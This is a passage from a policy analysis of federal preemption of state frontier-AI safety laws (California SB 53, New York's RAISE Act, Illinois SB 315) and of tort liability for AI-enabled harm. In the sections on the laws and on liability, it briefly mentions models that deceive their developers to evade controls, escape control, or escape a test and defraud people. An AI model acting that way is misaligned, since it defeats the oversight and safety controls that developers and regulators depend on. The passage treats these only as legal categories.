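Congress divided authority over vehicle emissions differently. California began statewide efforts against vehicle pollution in 1957, and carmakers at first argued that the state was a special case. They asked for national standards only after New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own rules, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. In 1967 Congress preempted every state except California, which can set stricter standards if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. The EPA may refuse only on limited grounds, such as that California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Since 1977 other states have been allowed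 to adopt California's standards but not to write different ones.

*California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts that federal officials largely borrowed their first emission standards from California. It also notes that the state required onboard emissions diagnostics in 1988, two years before Congress required them nationwide, and that by May 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia followed at least some of California's standards. These examples are good evidence that the federal government can learn from a stricter state. But this learning was much easier than it would be with catastrophic AI risks, because regulators could measure what came out of an exhaust pipe.

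Carmakers can meet two standards by building what Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* calls "federal cars" and "California cars", though many have applied California's standards to all their vehicles. A frontier developer can't cheaply train a second model, so a waiver allowing California to set stricter training rules would in practice let it write the national standard. However, a federal agency would have to approve that standard first, which would partly answer Ball and Rozenshtein's complaint that most Americans have no vote in California.

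The waiver was secure for decades but is now in doubt. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three waivers, including the one California needed to end most sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. They used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent agency rules without a Senate filibuster. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate Parliamentarian had both concluded that the act does not apply to waivers, because they are orders, not rules. Several states challenged the repeal, and a court heard arguments in February 2026, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards*, which listed no ruling as of June.

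In June and July 2026, the EPA sent Congress six more waivers. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to withdraw or correct its new classification of the waivers as rules, but acknowledged that she could not stop Congress from voting. The House then voted to revoke two of the six, which cover ships in port and harbor boats (Los Angeles Times, *California rules on air pollution from ships under challenge*, 2026). In late September, those measures still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. The EPA and fuel industry groups have appealed Howell's ruling, and the appeal was pending in early November (Setty, *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*, 2026).

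*EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* (Guillén, 2026) reports that automakers would face no federal or state tailpipe limits on greenhouse gases if Congress revoked California's remaining car waivers. Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* reports that the federal government has already abandoned nearly all its regulation of carbon pollution from cars. Congress paired preemption with federal standards in 1967, but the preemption can outlast the standards. A federal ceiling on AI rules could have the same result if a later administration repealed the federal safety duties but the ceiling remained. Congress could prevent this by making the preemption end whenever the federal duties do.

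### Drugs and medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs and high-risk medical devices before companies can sell them, but patients have very different rights to sue over the two. In 1976, Congress barred states from imposing any requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst during his heart procedure. Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices held that a state tort duty is the kind of requirement Congress had barred, so his claims failed. He could still have sued if the company had broken the FDA's own requirements.

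A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court voted six to three to uphold a $7.4 million award to a musician who had lost part of her arm. A clinic had injected her with an anti-nausea drug, which reached an artery. A Vermont jury decided that the drug's FDA-approved label should have warned more strongly against that kind of injection. Congress has never enacted a clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices, and the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA.

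The FDA had announced in 2006 that its approval of a label preempted claims like hers. The Court gave the announcement no weight, partly because the agency had reversed its long-held position without giving states or the public a chance to comment. The FTC did ask for comments on its AI statement, but courts may still be skeptical when an agency tries to preempt state law by announcing an opinion.

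The wording of the statute explains most of the difference between the catheter and the drug, but not the result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), in which the Court let a patient sue over a faulty pacemaker despite the same device clause. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker because it resembled an older model, in a type of review that averaged about 20 hours. Full approval, which the catheter in *Riegel* had, took about 1,200 hours. The Court thus gave less protection from lawsuits to a product that the government had examined less closely. By that reasoning, a developer that volunteers for a CAISI test would have a weak claim to protection, since CAISI has no power to reject a model.

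The law also produces results that are hard to defend. In 2011 the Court barred claims over the labels of generic drugs, because their makers have to copy the brand-name label and can't strengthen it on their own. A patient's right to sue may depend on which version the pharmacist supplied. If Congress writes a preemption clause for frontier AI, it needs to specify whether a "requirement" includes a jury's verdict, and check whether a developer would have been free to take the precaution the jury demanded.

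### Whether preemption should wait for experience

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has usually preempted state laws on new technologies to keep national markets uniform, restrain an outlier state or use federal expertise. It has typically replaced the state rules with a federal one. The paper goes too far in reading *Murphy v. NCAA* to require a federal rule every time, since the airline act replaced state control of fares mainly with competition. But Congress had decided that nobody should regulate fares, and almost no one in Congress has argued for leaving frontier safety unregulated.

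They think the best time to preempt is after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before they become entrenched. In September 2025 they saw no urgent need for preemption because no state had yet enacted a frontier safety law. Three states have since done so. If those three laws conflict, an advocate of preemption could fairly use their test to argue that the time has come.

Fu and Phillips-Robins also argue that Congress can act quickly when one state goes too far. Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically modified food, and President Obama signed a weaker federal replacement less than a month after Vermont's rule took effect in 2016. The strongest reply is that the replacement came so soon after the rule took effect only because Vermont had given companies two years to prepare. If a generation of frontier models lasts about four months, two years is six generations.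 A food company can also go back to its old label, but a developer may never recover the advantage it loses when a bad rule delays a model.

In *AI Federalism*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Bullock (2025) argues that nobody can decide in advance how best to divide authority over a new technology. Cities first regulated electricity, for example. States largely took over from 1907, and the federal government took partial control in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales. Bullock accepts that Congress may sometimes remove state rules without replacing them, as it did for airlines. But the airline act covered a narrow and familiar subject, while an equivalent of the 2025 AI moratorium would have barred nearly every state law about airplanes. He thinks Congress should preempt only state laws on subjects that its own AI policies cover, such as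 whistleblower protection or published safety plans.

Nuclear power is the strongest counterexample to Bullock's argument. Congress made radiation safety a federal responsibility before any state had tried to regulate a reactor, and it capped damages before the industry had an accident record. A defender of early preemption could add that Congress would learn little by waiting about events as rare as AI catastrophes. Bullock grants that premature state rules can become hard to undo and that a polarized Congress may struggle to correct them one at a time.

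The nuclear example supports early federal regulation much better than early preemption alone. In 1954 the government already had reactors, scientists and a licensing agency. The agencies for aircraft and medical devices could also keep a product off the market, and both had learned from crashes or injuries how their products tended to fail. Frontier AI has no comparable agency, since developers can decline CAISI's tests. Researchers also still disagree about which failures are most likely.

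A frontier model reaches every state at once, which is a good argument for one set of product standards. Drugs and airliners also reach every state, and Congress responded by creating agencies with the power to approve them. Companies that expect federal control to be lighter may be disappointed. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse both the NRC and the FDA of slowing innovation more than safety requires.

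The speed of AI development is a better reason not to follow the old timetable. California had about ten years to develop its emissions rules before Congress preempted other states, and thirty generations of frontier models could pass in that time. But a federal ceiling would become outdated just as quickly as a state rule, and Congress might be slow to correct it. Bullock suggests limiting preemption to two years. He thinks even three may be too long, since ChatGPT had not been released three years before he wrote. Two years would be enough to collect incident reports and compare audits. If Congress had not built a working federal system by then, the states could resume making their own rules.

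## State frontier laws so far: content, copying, enforcement and cost

Fu and Phillips-Robins would have Congress preempt state laws on a new technology once those laws start to conflict. Three states now have frontier safety laws that can be checked for conflicts. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and applied from January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its main duties begin in 2028.

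### What the three laws require

The table compares the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
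| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Published safety plan | Large developers, with yearly review | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
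| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle safety incidents | None in the act | For staff who handle safety incidents |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Federal standard that can take the law's place | For incident reports only | For incident reports only, with a copy to New York | For the whole act, if the federal standard includes equivalent audits |

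All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

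A large developer's safety plan must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The laws require the developer to follow its own plan, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't, but none of them sets the danger threshold or forbids the release of a model that crosses it. This gives companies a reason to promise little, because a vague commitment is hard to break. But the plans are public, so customers and journalists can see which companies have promised the least.

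The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under all three laws, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a model's weights in March and used them to hurt someone in September, the developer would not have to report the theft as such until September. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has to report that even if nobody was hurt. For most incidents, the injury requirement probably matters more than whether the reporting deadline is 72 hours or 15 days.

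The penalties are small relative to these companies' revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a $3 million penalty is 0.6 percent. SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties. The penalty clauses also apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the Attorney General can't seek a civil penalty under any of the three acts.

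Whistleblower protection matters more when regulators depend on what companies tell them. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or breaking the law. Both require large developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and receive monthly updates. California also provides that once an employee shows in a lawsuit that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general employment law.

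New York did more to equip its regulator. Its new office can write rules, may consider additional reporting duties, and charges large developers for the program's running costs. Illinois also bills developers for its administrative costs. These fees partly address Ball and Rozenshtein's worry about state budgets, at least for reading reports and checking plans.

Illinois's audit requirement is the biggest difference between the laws. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year and give the auditor the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer still chooses the auditor, so there is still a risk that the auditor will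 be lenient.

The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it complied with the act. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the safety plan is good enough to prevent a catastrophe. The House draft would have auditors judge that as well, with a new review every six months, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### When a federal standard would satisfy a state

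All three legislatures planned for federal action by letting a developer meet a federal standard instead of a state one. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, and only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Illinois lets a federal standard replace the whole act to the extent that the developer meets it, but only if the standard also requires equivalent outside audits. Federal guidance can qualify in all three states, so Congress would not necessarily have to pass a statute.

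The House draft shows how hard these conditions might be to meet. It would give developers 15 days to report most incidents, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft would require reports of some incidents that caused no actual harm, but would leave out deceptive models. Even California might therefore hesitate to treat the draft's incident rules as equivalent to its own. Equivalence would not matter for state laws that specifically regulate model development, because the draft would preempt them, but it would matter if Congress chose a federal floor instead.

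A developer cannot satisfy any of the three laws by complying with another state's law. A company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours still has to report it to California, even though New York's deadline is shorter.

### California's verifiers and auditors

California's SB 53 does not require audits, but in 2026 the legislature passed two laws on who may perform them. Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on September 9, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026). The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a process for approving and regulating independent verification organizations, private bodies that would assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405, which he signed the same day, requires the agency to create a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters. CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for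 auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

A news article posted by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the two laws as infrastructure for a voluntary system of outside review. No developer has to hire a verifier. Illinois, by contrast, requires an audit but does not license auditors. The two states' laws could work together if developers hired auditors from California's registry for their Illinois audits. However, the first Illinois audits are due in 2028, possibly a year before the registry opens.

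California lawmakers scaled back SB 813 as it moved through the legislature. The January 2026 version, described in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, but lawmakers later gave the job to an existing agency. Wiener had similarly dropped a proposed regulator from SB 1047 to get the bill passed. Virginia's legislature was even more cautious. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have licensed verifiers, but the version that passed only orders a study of the idea.

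When he announced the signing, McNerney said that California was taking the lead because Washington "is unable or unwilling to do so", according to his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. His claim that California leads is fair with respect to licensing. But a voluntary license is valuable only if someone rewards a developer for getting it, such as an insurer, a large customer or a court deciding whether the company took reasonable care.

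### Copies and experiments

New York and Illinois mostly reused the text of California's SB 53. That law lists ten subjects a safety plan must cover, and both later laws list the same ten in the same order. The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are also the same, apart from trivial differences in wording. New York's lawmakers also copied California's statement of purpose, changing "but" to "and".

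Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's legislature passed the original bill in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, which lawmakers introduced as an amendment on January 6, 2026. The amendment replaced the original article with one modeled on SB 53. SB 53 had been in force for only five days, so New York could not have chosen California's version because of its results. Lawmakers may have wanted to spare developers two different sets of rules, which is sensible but gives up the chance to compare them.

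Illinois then combined the two laws, taking the whistleblower provisions from California and the 72-hour deadline, higher penalties, developer fees and a registration-style disclosure statement from New York. It was also the first state to enact an audit duty, though SB 1047 had proposed one earlier.

The proposals before the Illinois legislature varied more than the three states' laws do. Lawmakers there had at least four other designs before them in the same session.

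- HB 3506 would have required a public risk report every 90 days and a yearly outside audit, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*.
- HB 4705 combined public-safety plans, child-protection plans and audits, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*.
- SB 3444 would have let developers comply by accepting the European Union's safety rules or signing an agreement with a federal agency, and it would have lapsed if overlapping federal rules appeared, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*.
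- HB 4799 used the title of California's act and proposed "ILCompute", a counterpart to the public computing project in SB 53, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026).

If different states had enacted the first three of these, the states would be closer to a policy laboratory. But the three state laws are near-copies, so together they are not much more likely than a single law to include a good rule. Illinois's audit requirement improves the odds, but nobody can yet estimate by how much.

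There is no sign that any of these legislatures changed a rule because of what happened under another state's law, and the dates make it unlikely. Illinois held its final votes at the end of May 2026, when SB 53 had been in effect for less than five months. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* attributes the late changes to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. Those changes clarified what auditors must be qualified to do and how they must protect company secrets. The legislature was learning from people who had studied the draft, which is useful but can happen without another state having passed a law.

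The laws could still allow comparisons later. From 2027, California and New York will receive reports of the same incidents on different deadlines, and Illinois's auditors will be able to compare developers' public claims with their internal records. But California's first summary of incident reports is due from January 1, 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Developers could release about six generations of frontier models between the first summary and the last.

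### What the public can know about SB 53

SB 53 has been in force for nearly a year, but outsiders can judge only part of its record. Developers must publish their safety plans and transparency reports. The state legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily, so counting plans would overstate the law's effect. Better measures would be whether the plans became more specific after January 2026 and whether companies that had published nothing began to do so.

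Much less is public about incidents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, along with developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to report publicly on incidents until 2027, when it will combine the reports and remove the names. As of early December 2026, the state has not had to disclose how many incident reports it has received, if any.

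A penalty suit would normally appear in court records, but the act does not require the Attorney General to disclose an investigation, a warning or an informal agreement with a company. The Attorney General's yearly report, also due from 2027, covers what whistleblowers have reported and need not mention penalties. A lack of published enforcement records would therefore not prove that companies are obeying the law or that the state is ignoring it.

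California has good reason to keep incident reports secret, since one might explain how to steal a model. But the secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge how well SB 53 works. If the state's first summary shows no incidents, readers won't know whether the models behaved well, the law's definition of an incident was too narrow or companies failed to report. The federal government may learn more, because the act lets California pass individual reports to federal agencies. This could help the federal testing program, since CAISI could use the reports to decide what to test.

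### Utah's HB 286

The three states with frontier laws all had Democratic governors when the laws were signed, but the most closely watched bill to fail in 2026 was a Republican one, Utah's HB 286. Its sponsor in the Utah House was Doug Fiefia, a former sales manager at Google. The bill used the same thresholds as the enacted laws, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

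HB 286 also went beyond the California model. It would have required large developers to publish a child-protection plan if their chatbots had at least a million monthly users and children could foreseeably use them. The bill passed a House committee unanimously. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate.

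Broadband Breakfast credits the White House with helping to stop Utah's bill. The sequence of events supports that, though many bills die in a legislature's second chamber for ordinary reasons. The administration did not need the power to preempt state law, because a letter to a friendly majority leader was enough. Stopping the bill also prevented a test of whether combining child safety with catastrophic risk makes a law harder to run, which supporters of uniform rules might have found informative.

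Opposing the White House did not obviously hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he defeated a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. Primary voters weigh many issues, so the result is weak evidence that they wanted an AI law, but it does suggest that a Republican can sponsor one and still win.

The evidence of support from both parties is stronger in Illinois. SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, and its sponsors included 11 Republicans, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The wider campaign against preemption also has support from both parties. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* describes the letter from more than 200 state lawmakers against the House draft as bipartisan. Still, all three comprehensive frontier laws were enacted in states with Democratic governors,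 and Utah's experience may discourage other states with Republican governors from trying.

### Duplicated duties and conflicting ones

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form a patchwork or a single national framework. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois had added to "an emerging patchwork". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the same laws as "essentially a national framework", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also treats them as one template. The descriptions differ partly because "patchwork" can mean that a company cannot obey every state's law at once, or only that it must file similar documents in several states.

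As written, the California, New York and Illinois laws allow a large developer to comply with all three. It can publish one safety plan for all three states, written to meet New York's more detailed requirements. It can report every incident within 72 hours, which also meets California's deadline. It can hire an auditor for Illinois without breaking any rule in the other two states. A conflict would arise if one state required a developer to publish something that another required it to keep secret. But each law lets a developer redact documents where necessary to comply with any federal or state law, which would resolve most such conflicts.

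The state laws duplicate some paperwork, but only a modest amount. Each state requires a summary of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months, so a large developer will send 12 a year once all three laws apply. Illinois also requires a yearly disclosure statement and an audit report, and New York requires a disclosure statement every two years. That comes to about 14 routine filings a year. If all fifty states passed Illinois's law, a developer would have to file 200 summaries, 50 disclosure statements and 50 audit reports a year. It could write most of these documents once and send copies to every state, but someone would still have to manage the deadlines and answer questions from fifty offices.

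Penalties can also add up across states. A developer that broke its safety plan for the first time might face a $1 million penalty in each of the three states. A later failure could cost up to $1 million in California and $3 million in each of the others, for a total of $7 million. The three attorneys general could also interpret the same wording differently. If New York decided that a plan lacked detail and California accepted it, the company would in effect have to follow New York's interpretation.

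The laws may also diverge over time. New York's office can write its own rules, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. A change in one state could leave a company covered there and exempt elsewhere. This would add costs, but companies could still comply with every state's law.

California and Illinois accept part of the case for uniform rules when they override their own cities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists the ban on local AI rules as a distinctive feature of the Illinois law, but California's SB 53 also overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. State lawmakers who oppose federal preemption can reply that cities have less expertise and that a state law replaces the local rules. That reply would not work against a federal statute that set equally strong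 duties.

Most of the state AI laws usually cited as a patchwork are not about frontier safety. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 131 new state AI laws in November 2025. Only one of the three frontier safety laws, SB 53, had been enacted by then, so frontier safety laws made up less than 1 percent of the total. Connecticut's SB 5 is a broad AI law that, among other things, makes employers disclose whether mass layoffs are related to AI. CCIA opposed it in 2026, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". The state lawmakers who wrote to Congress also mixed frontier safety with other subjects. They defended laws on copyright, privacy and discrimination because they feared that companies would use a clause about model development to challenge those laws in court.

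### The $600 billion estimate and the cost of compliance

CCIA's estimate has the same problem of scope. S&P Global (2025) reports that the association predicted a ten-year pause on state AI rules would gain the federal government $600 billion from 2026 through 2035, partly through cheaper government purchasing. About $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, attributes to faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. The remaining $39 billion comes to less than $4 billion a year.

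The federal government collects about 17 cents in taxes for each dollar the economy produces. To collect another $561 billion over the decade, it would need the economy to produce roughly $3.3 trillion more, a little under 1 percent of likely US output. The estimate therefore assumes that state AI laws would hold back the whole economy by nearly 1 percent on average. That might be possible if many states passed strict rules on how businesses use AI, but it is very hard to believe of laws that require a few companies to publish plans and report incidents.

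Dividing $600 billion by 131 would not give SB 53's share, because some laws cost far more than others. CCIA's estimate, as reported, also excludes losses from harms that state laws might prevent. It covers a ten-year pause on many kinds of AI rules, while the House draft would suspend rules on model development for three years. The estimate is therefore not enough to determine whether Congress should preempt the RAISE Act, even if all of CCIA's assumptions are correct.

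The estimate would be more relevant if a state blocked or delayed frontier models. Businesses across the country build products on the same few models, so a long delay could slow adoption everywhere. But none of the three current laws requires a developer to get a state's permission before releasing a model.

Developers' spending on compliance would be a better measure, but CCIA's figure doesn't provide it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) doesn't either. It estimated that an earlier version of the auditor program would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, an expense that could be shared among auditors of all kinds of AI.

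CAISI's budget figures, which imply at most about $4 million per published report, give a rough sense of what an audit might cost. An Illinois audit should usually cost less, because the auditor examines records and controls instead of running a long series of experiments. If it did cost the full $4 million, and the developer also hired ten people at $400,000 each to handle the three states' paperwork, the total would be $8 million. That would be 1.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.16 percent for one with $5 billion in revenue.

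Fifty separate audits at $4 million each would cost $200 million a year, or 40 percent of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large. If the states agreed to accept a single audit, the developer would pay for it once, however many states required it.

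## Civil liability: state tort law or a federal rule

Penalties under the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws go to the state, so a factory owner whose machines burn out because a model helped someone attack them would have to sue for compensation under tort law. Tort law applies to frontier developers without any new statute. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability "America's current default governance mechanism" for developing these models and wants to replace part of it. Many people who want frontier safety to be a federal matter agree that Congress should act on liability, but they disagree about whether developers should owe more or less than they do now.

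### What a victim has to prove

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates. No court has yet settled what a reasonable frontier developer does. A jury could consider competitors' practices, federal guidance and the safety plans that state laws require large developers to publish. A developer that ignored its own plan would struggle to argue that its conduct was reasonable. The disclosure laws may therefore make private suits easier to win, even though they don't give victims a new right to sue.

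Product liability concerns the product more than the company's conduct. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm even if it took every possible care. For design defects, however, many states require proof that a safer design was feasible, so courts must still consider much of what they would in a negligence case. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI over her son's suicide, but only where the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

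Ball accepts that a developer should be liable if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people. The dispute is mostly about models that customers misuse. The developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm, and courts often agree if the crime was hard to foresee. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, victims sued the company they believed had made the fertilizer in the bomb, and a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the crime was hard to foresee. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a federal judge let claims against the airlines and Boeing proceed, because passenger screening and secure cockpit doors exist partly to stop hijackers. Frontier developers are more like the airlines, since their own safety plans cover cyberattacks and weapons.

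The victim must also show that the attack would probably have failed without the model. Ball and Rozenshtein point out that an attacker may leave no detailed record of what they asked a model to do. Even a full record might not be enough. Suppose experts agree that an attacker this skilled succeeds 50 percent of the time with the model and 30 percent of the time with other tools, and that the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked. Of every 50 attacks that succeed with the model, 30 would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference is 40 percent. A civil court requires more than 50 percent, so the victim gets nothing. If the attacker's chance without the model were 20 percent, the figure would rise to 60 percent and the victim could recover full damages.

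By this arithmetic, the model has to more than double the attacker's chance of success. Safety evaluations that compare people's success with and without a model measure something close to this increase, so federal tests could supply evidence for lawsuits under state law. The "other tools" include rival models, so as more companies offer models with similar abilities, each can argue more plausibly that its own model made no difference.

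### A $2 billion attack in twelve states

Suppose an attacker abroad uses a San Francisco developer's model to break into the control systems of power plants and factories in twelve states, including California. The attack destroys $100 million of equipment in each state, or $1.2 billion in total. Other businesses lose $800 million of income while the power is out. Nobody gets hurt, and nobody finds the attacker. The figures are invented.

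The owners of the plants and factories would sue the developer. So would their insurers, because an insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue. Claims from businesses that lost only income would probably fail, because in most states a business can't recover lost income from a negligent stranger unless the negligence also damaged its own property. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost money during a large gas leak near Los Angeles.

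The owners could sue in California, where the developer has its headquarters. They could also try suing in their own states, since the Supreme Court held in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) that a company serving a state's market can face suits there over related injuries. The developer might argue that its sales in Ohio had nothing to do with an attacker in another country.

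Federal courts can hear state-law claims worth more than $75,000 if no plaintiff is from the same state as any defendant. Most owners outside California could therefore sue in federal court, and a panel of judges could send all the federal cases to one judge for the stages before trial. An owner based in California would have to sue in state court.

Federal judges apply state law to these claims under *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), so suing in federal court would not produce a federal rule. They must also follow the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit. For property damage, those rules usually select the law of the place where the damage happened, so one judge might have to apply twelve states' laws to one attack.

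Those laws can give very different results. Suppose every jury finds the developer negligent and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the attacker, 30 percent to the developer and 10 percent to the owners, who had ignored warnings to update their software. Massachusetts would let an owner collect the attacker's share from the developer. In Texas, a defendant with no more than half the fault generally pays only its own share. Virginia bars a negligence claim if the victim was even slightly at fault. The table is based on the assumption that four of the twelve states follow the Massachusetts rule, six the Texas rule and two the Virginia rule.

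| Rule on shared fault | Number of states | Developer owes in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer also owes the attacker's share | 4 | $90 million | $360 million |
| Developer owes only its own share | 6 | $30 million | $180 million |
| Any fault by the victim defeats the claim | 2 | Nothing | Nothing |
| All twelve states | 12 | | $540 million |

The developer owes 27 percent of the $2 billion. The victims and their insurers bear the other $1.46 billion.

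The largest developers could afford to pay $540 million in damages, but one with only $300 million in assets and insurance would go bankrupt. The bankruptcy court would halt the lawsuits and pay lenders with collateral first. If the company had no other debts, the plaintiffs would get about 56 cents for each dollar it owed them. Shareholders would lose their investment but would not have to pay the rest. A developer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful, because a $2 billion disaster would cost this company no more than a $300 million one.

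### The case for a federal rule

The attack in the example exploited the same model, with the same safeguards, in every state. Yet a Massachusetts owner recovers 90 percent of its loss and a Virginia owner recovers nothing. Congress could treat them alike by setting a single rule, but which rule it chose would matter more than uniformity. If the Massachusetts rule applied in all twelve states, the developer would owe $1.08 billion. It would owe $360 million under the Texas rule and nothing under the Virginia rule.

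Another advantage of a federal rule is that it could set a single standard of care. If a jury in one state decides that a developer should have added a safeguard or delayed a release, the company may have to change the model for everyone. Ball objects that judges and juries "with no particular expertise" would write the first real standards for frontier AI, and that the law would depend on whichever case came first. He thinks one bad ruling could set American companies back by months in their competition with China. A federal statute would help if it specified in some detail what developers must do. If Congress only required "reasonable care", juries would still have to decide what that meant, and two juries in the same city might disagree.

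States also have a reason to favor local victims over distant companies. Richard Neely, a judge on West Virginia's highest court, admitted in 1988 that he would keep moving money from out-of-state companies to injured local plaintiffs as long as the law allowed. Courts can therefore create the same spillovers as legislatures. Neely thought the remedy was a national product liability law.

The federal government can also pay for losses that private insurers refuse to cover. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. For nuclear accidents, Congress promised only to consider further relief if the industry's fund ran out, but it has provided public money after another disaster. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, it limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage, sent all the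 lawsuits to one federal court in New York, and created a fund that paid victims and their families about $7 billion. The court still applied the law of the state where each plane crashed. Congress can therefore consolidate lawsuits and compensate victims without writing a national tort law.

States can also do this to some extent. In 2019 California set up a $21 billion fund, paid for by electric companies and their customers, to cover claims from wildfires started by power lines. But a state can borrow much less than the federal government, and it can't easily make developers elsewhere contribute to a fund for its residents.

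Ball also argues that lawsuits are a wasteful way to compensate people. He reports that victims receive roughly half of what defendants pay in tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs, compared with about 85 percent in the federal program for vaccine injuries. If they received half, the owners in the example would keep about $270 million of the $540 million. This is a good argument for a compensation fund but a weak one for protecting developers, since they could be the ones who pay into the fund.

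### The case for state tort law

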